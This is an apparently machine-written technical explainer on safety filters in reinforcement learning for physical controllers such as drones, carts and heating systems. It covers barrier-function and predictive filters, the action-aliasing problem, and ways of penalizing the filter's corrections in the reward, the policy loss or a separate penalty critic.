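# Penalizing safety-filter corrections in reinforcement learning

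## What does a safety filter correct, and why does the policy not learn from the correction alone?

A safety filter is a program that sits between a learned controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes safe actions through unchanged, and replaces unsafe ones with a safe action, usually the nearest. Research groups have used such filters when flying small drones and racing miniature cars. Many training methods also penalize the controller according to how much the filter changes each action, so that over time it proposes safe actions by itself. They use this correction penalty because information is lost when the filter replaces an action.

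These controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives the system's state x (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt) and outputs an action u (say, the thrust of each rotor). The system then moves to a new state, and the algorithm receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, usually without a model of how the system moves.

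For continuous actions, most current algorithms train a policy network alongside a critic network. The critic, written q(x,u), estimates the return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. In the simplest version, the policy is deterministic, so it gives one action per state. For each state in the data, the algorithm computes which change in the action would increase q and adjusts the policy's parameters to move the proposed action in that direction. The policy learns about its action in a state only from the slope of q with respect to that action, so a state where q is flat around the proposed action contributes nothing to the update.

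Learning by trial and error does not keep a policy within safety limits. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to track a figure-eight and set the position limits 5% tighter than the figure, so that perfect tracking would break them. With no filter and no penalty for violations, 82.8% of the training steps broke at least one limit. Such violations are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training this way on a real drone.

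### The nearest safe action

A filter F takes the state and the proposed action u and returns the executed action F(x,u). In its most common form it solves a small optimization problem at every time step:

F(x,u) = the action v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖², subject to v being safe in state x.

The safety filter F takes the state x and the policy's proposed action u, and returns the safe action closest to u, called the projection of u onto the safe set. If u is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged. The correction is the difference between u and F(x,u), and its size is the distance between them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the set of safe actions in each state is convex (it has no dents or holes), which guarantees exactly one closest point.

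An action is safe only if some way of acting afterwards keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. A car doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall is already unsafe, even though it has not hit anything, because no action can prevent the crash. Control theorists describe safety using sets of states. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines safety through this property. The hard part of building a filter is finding a test for this property that runs in real time. Most work on correction penalties uses a test based on either barrier functions or planning ahead.

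### Barrier functions and the size of the correction

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state: positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge, negative outside. The filter then limits how fast h may fall. The rule is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, in the simplest case a constant times h. Deep inside the safe set h may drop quickly. Near the edge it may only creep downwards, and on the edge it may not drop at all, so the system never crosses over.

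This is convenient for the large class of machines whose state obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where the action enters linearly. Then dh/dt is also linear in u, and the rule becomes one linear constraint on the action, a(x)·u ≥ b(x). The vector a(x) holds the sensitivity of dh/dt to each component of the action, and b(x) collects everything that does not depend on the action. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers can solve well within the time a control loop allows. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, and used the same program to pursue a performance goal subject to the safety condition.

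With a single constraint the program needs no solver at all. If a·u ≥ b, the proposal is safe and the correction is zero. If not, the closest safe action v lies on the boundary a·v = b, and the shortest way from a point to a flat boundary runs perpendicular to it, which here means along a. So v = u + λa for some number λ. Putting this into the boundary equation gives a·u + λ‖a‖² = b, hence

λ = (b − a·u)/‖a‖².

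The correction is the vector λa, whose length is λ‖a‖. Both cases together give

correction size = max(0, b − a·u)/‖a‖.

*Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (Matias and Silvestre, 2026) gives the same solution in control-theory notation. The numerator is the amount by which the proposal violates the constraint, so the size of the correction is that amount divided by ‖a‖.

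Because a barrier filter divides the violation by ‖a‖, the size of its correction measures how far the action has to move. A violation of 0.1 requires a correction of 0.1 where ‖a‖ is 1, but a correction of 1 where ‖a‖ is 0.1 and the action has little effect on h. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write that the magnitude of the correction measures how unsafe the proposed action was, which is true for a barrier filter only up to the factor ‖a‖. A penalty based on the size of the correction therefore also depends on ‖a‖.

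A one-dimensional case makes all of this easy to check. A cart rolls towards a wall one metre ahead, and the action u is its speed towards the wall in metres per second. Take h to be the distance to the wall and α(h) = h. Then dh/dt = −u, and the rule says −u ≥ −1, or simply u ≤ 1. If the policy proposes 1.2, the filter executes 1 and the correction is 0.2. If the policy proposes 3, the filter also executes 1, and the correction is 2. (In the formula, a = −1 and b = −1.)

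A barrier filter needs a function h, which can be found exactly only in special cases. Safety constraints can also conflict with actuator limits, such as a maximum braking force, leaving the quadratic program with no solution (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*). Even a filter that works as designed can keep the system from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers a controller that, without a filter, brings the system to its target from any starting point, and characterizes the unwanted resting points, unbounded trajectories and endless cycles that can arise under filtering. Kushwaha and Biron list both infeasible programs and deadlock among the open problems of barrier methods in reinforcement learning.

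### Filters that plan a way out

The predictive safety filter does not require finding h. At every time step, it checks that some sequence of actions would keep the system safe. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter with a model of the system and a small terminal set of states in which a known backup controller keeps the system safe forever. For a pendulum, these could be states in which it hangs nearly still near the bottom. The filter searches for a sequence of N actions such that the predicted states and the actions all respect the limits and the last predicted state lies in the terminal set. Among all such sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. The system executes that first action, and the search starts again at the next time step.

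If the proposed action can begin a safe plan, the distance is zero and the filter changes nothing. The rest of the plan is needed only to show that the first action does not make a later safety violation unavoidable.

Sometimes the search fails one step after succeeding. The filter then falls back on the remaining N − 1 actions of the old plan. With a perfect model, these still lead safely to the terminal set. If the search keeps failing, the system follows the old plan to its end, where the backup controller takes over. One successful search at the start is therefore enough to keep the system safe from then on.

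Because no real model is perfect, the full version of the method tightens the limits a little more with each predicted step, to allow for growing prediction error, and keeps plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. It then guarantees safety with a chosen probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without ever passing 185, using a planning horizon of 20 steps and a model learned along the way. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum stood upright and had broken no limits, while the same learning policy without the filter did break them. The filter also intervened less as training went on, which they attribute to the improving model. A falling intervention count in a paper may therefore reflect a less cautious filter, even if the policy has not improved.

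The guarantee is only as reliable as the model. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail and put the system at risk. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

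A barrier filter needs a good barrier function h in advance but is then fast, while a predictive filter needs less preparation but much more computation while the system runs. The choice hardly matters for the correction penalty, which needs only the proposed action and the executed action, because both filters provide them.

### Training behind the filter

When a filter is added only after training, the policy was trained without it, and the combination often performs worse than the policy alone. The alternative is filtered training, in which every proposed action passes through the filter before the system executes it.

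The algorithm learns from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward), and the action recorded can be either the one the policy proposed or the one executed after filtering. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy produced, have to store the proposed action, even though the next state and reward come from the executed one. The algorithm therefore treats the filter as part of the environment, like friction. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from other policies' data, may do the same or may store the executed action, treating it as an expert demonstration. A third option is to make the filter the last layer of the policy network, so that training differentiates through the projection.

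Training with a safety filter was much safer in the drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. The share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 82.8% to 0.22% when they filtered every action, started every episode in a state that the filter could certify, and penalized corrections. The remaining violations occurred because they had softened the limits so that the filter would always find a solution.

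A policy can learn from a safety filter's corrections only if its training data reflects them. The ordinary reward does not, so the policy does not learn what is safe from the corrections alone, even after thousands of them.

### Two proposals, one reward

In the cart example, the filter executes 1 whether the policy proposes 1.2 or 3, so the cart ends up in the same place and the reward is the same. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish a small overshoot from a large one. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, where the filter maps many unsafe proposals to one executed action and they all earn the same reward. In more than one dimension, the proposals mapped to the same action lie on a line extending outward from a boundary point, perpendicular to the boundary. At a corner, where two constraints meet, the filter maps a whole wedge of proposals to a single action.

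The value q(x,u) is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so two proposals that lead to the same reward and the same next state have the same q. An accurate critic that scores proposals is therefore flat beyond the boundary. For the cart, q(x,u) = q(x,1) for every u above 1. The policy learns only from the critic's slope, which is zero in this region.

If the critic instead scores executed actions and we differentiate through the filter, it has a useful gradient at the executed action, but that gradient must pass through the derivative of the projection to reach the policy. For the cart, F(x,u) equals 1 for all u above 1, so its derivative there is zero. For a single linear constraint in several dimensions, differentiating the formula for v gives the matrix I − aaᵀ/‖a‖², which removes the component of the gradient along a and leaves the rest unchanged.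 The policy can still learn to move the executed action along the boundary, but it gets no signal to bring its proposed action back to the boundary.

The two failures differ in severity. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the derivative of the projection always vanishes because of geometry, whereas the critic is flat only to the extent that it is accurate. A neural network that has not learned the plateau perfectly may slope in a helpful direction, so a worse critic can, by luck, lead to a better policy. But the approximation error could just as well make the critic slope outwards.

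If the filter stays on, whether this matters depends on what the best safe action is. If the cart should go as fast as safety permits, the best executed action is 1, and a policy that proposes 3 loses nothing. But if the best speed is 0.5, a policy stuck at 3 executes 1 every time it visits this state and earns less than it could. It also has no gradient to follow, because the filter changes both 2.9 and 3 to 1, so they earn the same reward.

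Markgraf and colleagues show the same thing for a simulated quadrotor whose task is to balance, where the best action is usually safe anyway. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random actions in it, and updated a deterministic policy for 50 steps to increase the critic's value estimate. Without a filter, the policy reached the best safe action. With a filter in the environment, the policy's action stayed outside the safe set throughout, and even after projection it would not have been the best one.

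Randomness can help a policy learn to make safe proposals if its mean is close to the safe range. Many algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws each proposal from a distribution around a mean. If the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, a cart policy with mean 1.2 proposes a value below 1 about one time in three, and those proposals earn a different reward. With mean 3, this happens about three times in 100,000, which is too rare for the policy to learn from. Among unsafe proposals, the reward still doesn't favor those closer to the limit over those farther away.

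### Reliance and chattering

Since the reward does not keep the policy's proposals close to the safe set, they can drift away from it. The policy comes to rely on the filter. It keeps proposing 3 because the filter has always changed 3 to 1, and without the filter the cart would carry out 3. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn of this dependence, and in their simulations a policy trained behind the filter with only a light penalty lost nearly all of its return when the filter was removed. They do not regard this as a defect of the method, because they assume that the filter stays on in operation. That assumption is fair for a drone with spare computing power, but less so where the filter may fail or where someone hopes to remove it to save computation.

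The other consequence, chattering, occurs with the filter in place. The policy steers towards a limit, the filter stops it and perhaps pushes it back, and the policy steers towards the limit again, so the inputs oscillate between those the policy proposes and those the filter allows. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) studied chattering on a palm-sized Crazyflie drone, which swung back and forth near the limit by 16.3 cm on average under a standard predictive filter. They note that barrier filters and filters based on reachability analysis can chatter too.

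Rapid switching can cause a more serious problem than jerky flight. A filter's guarantee holds only if its model's error stays within a certain bound, which engineers usually estimate from ordinary motion. Rapid switching can take the system outside the conditions where that estimate is accurate, and the filter's interventions may then cause the violation they were meant to prevent.

Changing the filter can solve part of the chattering problem. The standard predictive filter minimizes only the correction at the current step, so it tends to let the system run right up to the limit and then brake hard. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the filter simulate the policy several steps ahead and minimize the sum of the upcoming corrections, which makes it intervene earlier and more gently. With a horizon of ten steps, the swing shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. They also considered a more obvious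 fix, penalizing fast changes of the input, but rejected it for general use because it also slows down fast manoeuvres that are safe.

A smoother filter still leaves the policy as it was, pressing against the limit at every step. To change the proposals, the training signal has to tell 1.2 from 3, and the simplest way is to write the correction into the reward. (The charge can also enter the policy's training loss or a critic of its own.) With the squared size of the correction and a penalty weight w, a proposal of 1.2 costs the cart 0.04w and a proposal of 3 costs 4w. Beyond the boundary the charge grows with slope 2w(u − 1), so the plateau tilts back towards the safe set, most steeply for the proposals that have strayed farthest, and within the safe set the immediate charge is zero. For any filter F, the reward that the policy trains on becomes

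r(x, F(x,u)) − w‖u − F(x,u)‖².

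## Where can the penalty enter: the reward, the policy loss or a separate critic?

Most methods subtract the penalty from the reward, because this leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Training that differentiates through the filter can use two other designs. One adds the penalty at each state to the loss that the policy minimizes, and the other trains a second critic to predict future penalties. On the cart, all three push a proposal of 3 back towards 1 equally hard. They differ in how they act near the boundary and inside the safe set, and in whether they count later corrections.

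### The penalty in the reward

Write π(x) for the action that the policy proposes in state x, and θ for the policy's parameters. With an off-policy algorithm and a deterministic policy, one training step looks like this:

1. The policy proposes u, which is π(x) plus a little noise so that it tries new actions. The filter computes F(x,u), the system executes it and moves to x′, and the algorithm receives the task reward r.
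2. The algorithm stores the record (x, u, r − w‖u − F(x,u)‖², x′).
3. It draws a batch of stored records, computes for each the target y = r − w‖u − F(x,u)‖² + γ q(x′, π(x′)), and adjusts the critic to shrink (y − q(x,u))².
4. For each state in the batch, it moves θ in the direction ∇θπ(x) · ∇u q(x,u), with the critic's slope taken at u = π(x).

In the last step, ∇u q is the slope of the critic with respect to the action, and ∇θπ measures how each parameter shifts the action. Only the second step differs from ordinary training behind a filter, and a few lines of code around the simulator can implement it without changing the learning algorithm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' formula also covers training in which the system executes the unfiltered action. In that case, the filter only computes how it would have changed the action, and the policy is penalized for that change.

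The target in step 3 carries a penalty back to earlier states. It contains the critic's value for the next state, so a penalty at one state lowers the target for the actions that led there. Each further round of updates lowers the targets one step further back, with the reduction multiplied by γ at each step.

This can lead the policy to change even actions that the filter did not correct. In the cart example, the filter allows a speed in m/s no greater than the distance to the wall in metres. Suppose each time step lasts half a second and the policy always proposes 1 m/s. One metre from the wall, this is just safe and incurs no penalty. Half a second later, the cart is 0.5 m from the wall, the filter cuts the proposal to 0.5 m/s, and the penalty is 0.25w. If the first action had been 0.6 m/s instead, the cart would now be 0.7 m from the wall and the penalty would be 0.09w. With γ = 0.9,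 this second-step penalty lowers the value of the first action by 0.225w if that action was 1 m/s, but by only 0.081w if it was 0.6 m/s. Both first actions were safe, but based on this penalty alone, an accurate critic would assign the slower one a higher value.

Markgraf and colleagues write this as a split of the critic's value into two parts,

q(x,u) = q_task(x,u) − q_pen(x,u),

where q_task is the expected discounted sum of task rewards and q_pen the expected discounted sum of penalties, starting with the present one. The policy gradient splits in the same way. A single network learns the difference and never represents either part separately.

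The earliest use of the reward penalty that Markgraf and colleagues cite is in a 2021 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger on the predictive safety filter. A robotics group at IBM was already penalizing unsafe proposals in 2017, as part of a more complicated update described below.

### Which action to store

The record in step 2 has to contain the proposed action, because the penalty depends on it. Suppose that one metre from the wall the policy has proposed 1, 1.2 and 3 equally often. The filter executed 1 every time, and the penalties were 0, 0.04w and 4w. If the algorithm stores the executed action with the penalized reward, it has three records of the same action with three different rewards. The critic fits their average, which includes a penalty of about 1.35w for an action that needs no correction, so the policy may learn to avoid the best safe action. The critic also has no records above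 1, so its slope there is extrapolated and gives the policy no reliable signal about proposing 3.

If there were no penalty, an off-policy algorithm could store either the proposed action u or the executed action F(x,u). When corrections are penalized, it can still learn from the executed action by storing a second record, (x, F(x,u), r, x′), without the penalty. This record is correct because the filter would have passed F(x,u) unchanged if the policy had proposed it, with the same reward and next state.

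On-policy algorithms with stochastic policies need the proposed action for another reason. They raise or lower the probability of an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's average in that state. This requires the gradient of log π(u|x), the logarithm of the probability density that the policy gives to the action. Because of action aliasing, the density of the executed actions has infinitely tall spikes on the boundary, so its logarithm can't be used in the gradient. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved that the gradient is correct if the algorithm evaluates log π at the action the policy sampled, before filtering, and uses the advantage of the filtered policy. Their proof approximates the projection by a smooth, locally invertible map, for which the ordinary formula holds,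 and then takes the limit as the approximation becomes exact.

### The penalty in the policy loss

When training differentiates through the filter, the critic scores executed actions only. Its records are (x, F(x,u), r, x′), and the policy update for a deterministic policy is

∇θπ(x) · M(x) · ∇v q(x,v), with v = F(x,u) and u = π(x),

where M is the derivative of the filter. Gros and colleagues derived M for curved as well as flat boundaries and showed that an algorithm which leaves it out generally follows a biased gradient. For a single linear constraint, M is the matrix I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² given earlier, so an unsafe proposal gets no signal to return to the boundary.

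Adding the penalty to the reward cannot fix this. What the critic learns from penalized rewards reaches the policy only through M, which removes exactly the direction in which an unsafe proposal would have to move. The critic also doesn't take the proposal as input, so it cannot attribute penalties to the proposals that caused them. The penalty therefore has to reach the policy without passing through the critic or M.

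Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, bypassed them by adding the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This is the distance loss. In the form that Markgraf and colleagues give for deterministic policies, one training step looks like this:

1. The policy proposes u, the system executes F(x,u), and the algorithm stores (x, F(x,u), r, x′) with the plain task reward.
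2. The algorithm draws a batch, computes the targets y = r + γ q(x′, F(x′, π(x′))), and fits the critic to them.
3. For each state in the batch, it computes the current proposal u = π(x), the filtered action v = F(x,u) and the derivative M.
4. It moves θ in the direction ∇θπ(x) · [M ∇v q(x,v) − 2w(u − v)].

The last term is the gradient of the distance loss w‖u − F(x,u)‖². For the cart, it equals the slope of the immediate penalty in the reward, which is 2w(u − 1) when u is above 1 and zero when u is below 1. In several dimensions, the gradient is 2w times the correction vector. M does not appear in it, even though F(x,u) depends on u, because M maps the correction vector to zero. A program can therefore treat the filtered action as a constant when it computes this term.

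The distance loss moves the proposal toward the boundary but not past it, because the gradient shrinks as the proposal approaches the limit. In the cart example, if the proposal u is the only parameter and the learning rate is η, each update multiplies the excess u − 1 by 1 − 2ηw. For η = 0.1 and w = 1, that factor is 0.8, so the excess falls about tenfold every ten updates but never reaches zero. The task critic doesn't help, because M is zero above 1. The proposal therefore settles at 1 even if the best speed is 0.5.

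In real training, a large enough step (ηw above 0.5) carries the proposal across the boundary, and an update meant for another state may do the same, since all states share one network. Once the proposal is inside, the filter passes it unchanged, M is the identity, and the task critic can move it towards 0.5. So the distance loss can bring a policy within reach of an interior optimum, but whether the policy crosses the boundary depends partly on chance.

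Chen and colleagues say the gradients of the distance loss point towards the interior of the safe set, while Markgraf and colleagues write that the loss can push proposals only as far as the boundary. Both are right, because the gradient points inwards but shrinks to zero at the boundary. When Markgraf and colleagues added the loss in a one-state example like the one described earlier, the proposal stopped at the boundary, short of the best safe action.

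Chen and colleagues arrived at the loss by drawing the gradient field around a safe set for two cases. If the best unconstrained action is unsafe, the gradients through the projection lead along the boundary to the best safe action, and the policy needs no extra loss. They expect this case to be common in energy systems. For example, heating a building less costs less, so the best comfortable setting usually lies at the edge of what the occupants will tolerate. If the best action lies inside the safe set, the gradients for an unsafe proposal do not lead inwards, and the extra loss helps. Because the safe set changes over time and engineers rarely know in advance which case will apply, Chen and colleagues recommend adding the loss unless the limits are certain to bind.

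In a simulated 600-square-metre space with a water-based heating system, the method, with a weight of 10, used 33,271 units of heating energy from January to March. This was about 8% less than the 36,068 units used by a version that also filtered its actions but did not pass gradients through the projection, though discomfort was slightly higher. The standard deviations were roughly 2,000 units over five random seeds. The comparison tests differentiation through the filter and cannot show how much the distance loss contributed.

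The distance loss also doesn't account for later states. When the cart is one metre from the wall, a policy that always proposes 1 gets no gradient from this loss, even though the filter will have to halve the proposal at the next step. The heating controller partly avoids this problem because its network proposes a plan of twelve quarter-hour settings, the filter projects the whole plan, and the loss counts the corrections to all twelve. The loss therefore covers the three hours in the plan, but not what the policy will propose when it plans again.

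### Penalizing the violation, and updating twice

*Resource Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Varakantham and Kumar, 2018) penalizes the policy for violating the constraints and does not measure the correction. The task is to distribute ambulances over base stations, or bicycles over docking stations, and the policy proposes each station's share of the fleet. The shares must add up to 1, and every region has a minimum and a maximum. The penalty is the total amount by which the proposal violates these limits.

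Suppose the policy proposes shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for four stations. They add up to 1.2, so the violation is 0.2. If no other limit binds, the filter takes 0.05 from each share, a correction of size 0.1. Apart from the squaring, the violation of a single linear constraint is ‖a‖ times the size of the correction, and here ‖a‖ is 2. In the cart example, the violation loss has slope w everywhere above 1.

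Their policy update is

∇θπ(x) · [∇u q(x,u) − w ∇u ν(u)], with u = π(x),

where ν is the total violation. The factor M is missing. In this method, which they call constrained projection, the filter chooses the action that the system executes, but the algorithm takes the critic's slope at the unfiltered proposal. Bhatia and colleagues are frank about the weakness. The critic has learned from feasible actions only, so its values at infeasible ones are, in their words, "practically ill defined". The penalty has to overpower whatever slope the critic happens to have out there, which may be one reason why the weights that worked best were so large: 1,000 for ambulances and 100,000 for bicycles.

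Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, combined a penalty on the proposed action with learning from the executed action. They first tested ordinary collision penalties, without a filter, on a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. They tried penalties of 20, 100, 200 and 1,000 points per collision. At 20 points the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and at 1,000 it stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets. Pham and colleagues then added a projection layer after the network, so that the arm executed only safe actions, and penalized the network for unsafe predictions.

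Each round of training makes two policy updates:

1. The algorithm updates the policy on the proposed action, with the penalty included.
2. It updates the policy again on the executed action.

If the cart policy proposes 3 and the filter substitutes 1, the first update makes 3 less likely, and the second makes 1 more likely if the outcome was good. The proof by Gros and colleagues does not cover the second update, because the correct gradient uses the unfiltered sample. The second update is closer to imitating the filter than to following the policy gradient. The projection layer is differentiable, but Pham and colleagues presented end-to-end training through it as a future possibility, so their method belongs as much with the reward penalty as with the policy losses.

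### A second critic for the penalties

Markgraf and colleagues wanted to differentiate through the filter and still count later corrections. They propose training q_pen, which the reward penalty leaves buried inside the ordinary critic, as a network of its own. This penalty critic has the same architecture as the task critic, but it scores proposed actions where the task critic scores executed ones. The algorithm therefore has to keep both actions:

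1. The policy proposes u, the system executes F(x,u), and the algorithm stores (x, u, F(x,u), r, x′).
2. The algorithm fits the task critic to y = r + γ q(x′, F(x′, π(x′))), as with the distance loss.
3. It fits the penalty critic to y_pen = w‖u − F(x,u)‖² + γ q_pen(x′, π(x′)).
4. It moves θ in the direction ∇θπ(x) · [M ∇v q(x,v) − ∇u q_pen(x,u)], with u = π(x) and v = F(x,u).

Step 3 uses the raw proposal π(x′) as the next action. If the algorithm filtered it first, q_pen would predict future penalties for a policy that needs no correction. The policy update is the same as for the distance loss, except that the slope of q_pen replaces 2w(u − v). M does not multiply this term, so it does not weaken the penalty's effect on the policy.

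Inside the safe set the current correction is zero, but q_pen can still have a slope because the action can lead to later corrections. In the half-second cart example, a first action u of at most 1 leads to a discounted penalty of 0.225wu² at the next step. At u = 1 the slope of that penalty is 0.45w, and with all later steps included the slope of q_pen is about 1.06w. The penalty critic therefore pushes the policy to slow down before the filter has to intervene, whereas the distance loss has zero gradient until the filter intervenes. If no corrections lie ahead, q_pen is flat inside the safe set, and only the task critic influences the proposal.

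Outside the safe set, an exact penalty critic has no advantage over the distance loss. All proposals above 1 lead to the same next state and therefore the same later penalties, so the slope of q_pen is 2w(u − 1), the same as for the distance loss. This slope falls to zero as the proposal decreases to 1, then jumps to 1.06w just below 1. With an exact critic, a proposal that starts above 1 would therefore also slow down and stop at the boundary. But a neural network fits a smooth curve through the jump, so some of the inward slope extends beyond the boundary and can move the proposal across it. This plausibly explains why the proposal in Markgraf and colleagues' one-state illustration reached the interior with the penalty critic but stopped at the boundary with the distance loss. The reward penalty has the same advantage because its critic contains the same q_pen.

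In the full experiments with a deterministic policy, the penalty critic did better in the two balancing tasks and an energy task. The distance loss did better in a navigation task where the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary of the safe set.

### When the reward penalty and the penalty critic coincide

For some algorithms the extra critic is redundant. A2C, a standard on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, trains a critic v(x) that scores states and takes no action as input. It estimates the advantage of an action from the errors

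δ = r + γ v(x′) − v(x)

at the current and later steps, giving less weight to later ones. This method is called generalized advantage estimation. Neither the proposed nor the executed action appears in δ. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage estimate by the gradient of log π, which the algorithm evaluates at the unfiltered sample whether the filter counts as part of the policy or as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the two views produce identical updates at every step, provided that training starts from the same parameters. The critic cannot go flat in the action, since it has no action input, and M does not appear in the gradient.

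Their formal proof covers training without penalties. They state that it extends to the reward penalty and the penalty critic, and a short calculation shows when this holds. Let c = w‖u − F(x,u)‖² be the penalty. With the penalty in the reward, a single critic v_w gives the error r − c + γ v_w(x′) − v_w(x). With two critics, the algorithm subtracts the penalty error c + γ v_pen(x′) − v_pen(x) from the task error r + γ v(x′) − v(x). The two methods give the same error if v_w = v − v_pen. Exact critics satisfy this condition, but two separately trained networks will generally satisfy it only approximately.

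The reported results mostly fit the analysis. For A2C, the figures for the two designs match to the last digit in the pendulum, quadrotor and navigation tasks, which is closer than one would expect from separately trained networks. They differ in the energy task, where at w = 0.5 the filter intervened 7.34 times on average with the reward penalty and 0.6 times with the penalty critic. This difference may be a clerical error, because the distance-loss results listed beside these figures are identical to those of the deterministic algorithm. The analysis leaves out PPO and SAC, two widely used algorithms whose policy updates depart from the plain policy gradient.

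The distance loss remains a separate method even for stochastic policies. Markgraf and colleagues apply it to the mean of the action distribution and the projection of that mean, so it penalizes the correction to the mean action rather than to each sampled action.

### Computing cost

Markgraf and colleagues timed the designs on one desktop processor, using TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. The table shows the time each design took for 10,000 training steps, divided by the time for a baseline that treats the filter as part of the environment and applies no penalty.

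| Task | Reward penalty | Differentiating through the filter, no penalty | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.0 | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.71 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 6.04 | 5.59 | 5.49 |
| Quadrotor | 1.0 | 12.01 | 10.51 | 9.02 |
| Energy management | 0.98 | 12.25 | 12.38 | 12.51 |

The reward penalty adds almost no computation, because the filter has already computed the executed action and the algorithm only subtracts it from the proposed one. Differentiating through the filter makes training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower. Adding the distance loss or the penalty critic to differentiation changes training time little, and in the quadrotor task both combinations were faster than differentiation alone.

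The algorithm is slower because it has to solve the projection problem and compute its derivative for every state in a batch at every policy update, while a filter in the environment solves one problem per time step. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the extra computation time to the derivatives, and it grows with the difficulty of the projection. In the navigation task, the filter only has to find the nearest point in a known set of actions. In the other three, it has to make sure that every possible next state, allowing for disturbances, is inside a safe set.

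The problem gets worse as the number of action dimensions grows. Bhatia and colleagues ruled out Pham and colleagues' layer because it had been shown on a robot with six action dimensions and they needed 95. They built an approximate version that solves the projection partly in closed form and report that it is orders of magnitude faster. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer differentiable solvers to narrow the gap, and note that some large safety problems split into smaller ones that can be solved in parallel. The extra computation is needed only during training, because in operation each design needs one projection per time step and no derivatives.

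## Does the penalty change what the policy optimizes, or only what it proposes?

A correction penalty changes the policy's objective from task reward to task reward minus penalties, but the actions it ends up taking need not change. If every proposal passes through the filter and the policy can represent any rule from states to actions, a positive penalty weight doesn't change the best achievable task return. It only rules out optimal policies that rely on the filter's corrections. Real training breaks these conditions in several ways, and the penalty can then reduce task return.

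### What the filter costs without a penalty

When w = 0, a perfect filter still lets the policy reach the same return as the best safe policy, even though the filter takes options away. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this result.

Their definition starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever. An action is safe if every next state it can lead to lies in this set. A filter is perfect if, in every state of the set,

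- it always returns a safe action, and
- it returns every safe action unchanged.

A filter can be perfect in this sense without choosing the nearest safe action. For the cart rolling towards a wall, a filter that replaced every unsafe speed with a full stop would also meet the definition.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, the system and reward function do not change over time, rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1, and the sets and functions involved meet some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter in place. And if a policy comes within ε of the best return achievable with the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could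 achieve.

The proof of the last part is short. Behind the filter, the best achievable value V satisfies

V(x) = max over all proposals u of [ r(x, F(x,u)) + γ · E V(x′) ],

where x′ is the next state after F(x,u). For a policy that may choose only safe actions, the best value satisfies

V(x) = max over all safe actions v of [ r(x,v) + γ · E V(x′) ].

The filter returns only safe actions, and it returns each safe action when the policy proposes it. Maximizing over all proposals u, with F(x,u) as the executed action, therefore gives the same result as maximizing over the safe actions directly. Since γ is below 1, only one bounded V solves the equation.

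The second condition in the definition matters a lot here, because a filter that blocks safe actions can lower the best possible return. Suppose that one metre from the wall the filter caps the cart's speed at 0.8 m/s, although 1 m/s would be safe. If the reward is the speed, the best return with this filter is 20% lower, and no training method can recover the difference. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best value is the same whether training treats the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, even if the filter isn't least restrictive. But that result compares two ways of using the same filter, so it doesn't show how much the filter lowers the return.

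Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car that either drives to a goal between pillars or circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. They filtered every action, did not penalize corrections, and ran each method with five random seeds. One of their filters simulates 100 steps ahead and overrides the policy unless a learned backup policy can bring the car to rest. With this filter, the car broke no limits during training in either task. In the goal task, its final return matched that of the same algorithm without a filter, and in the circle task it was clearly higher. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it directly, because nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks and neither of the two filters is known to be perfect.

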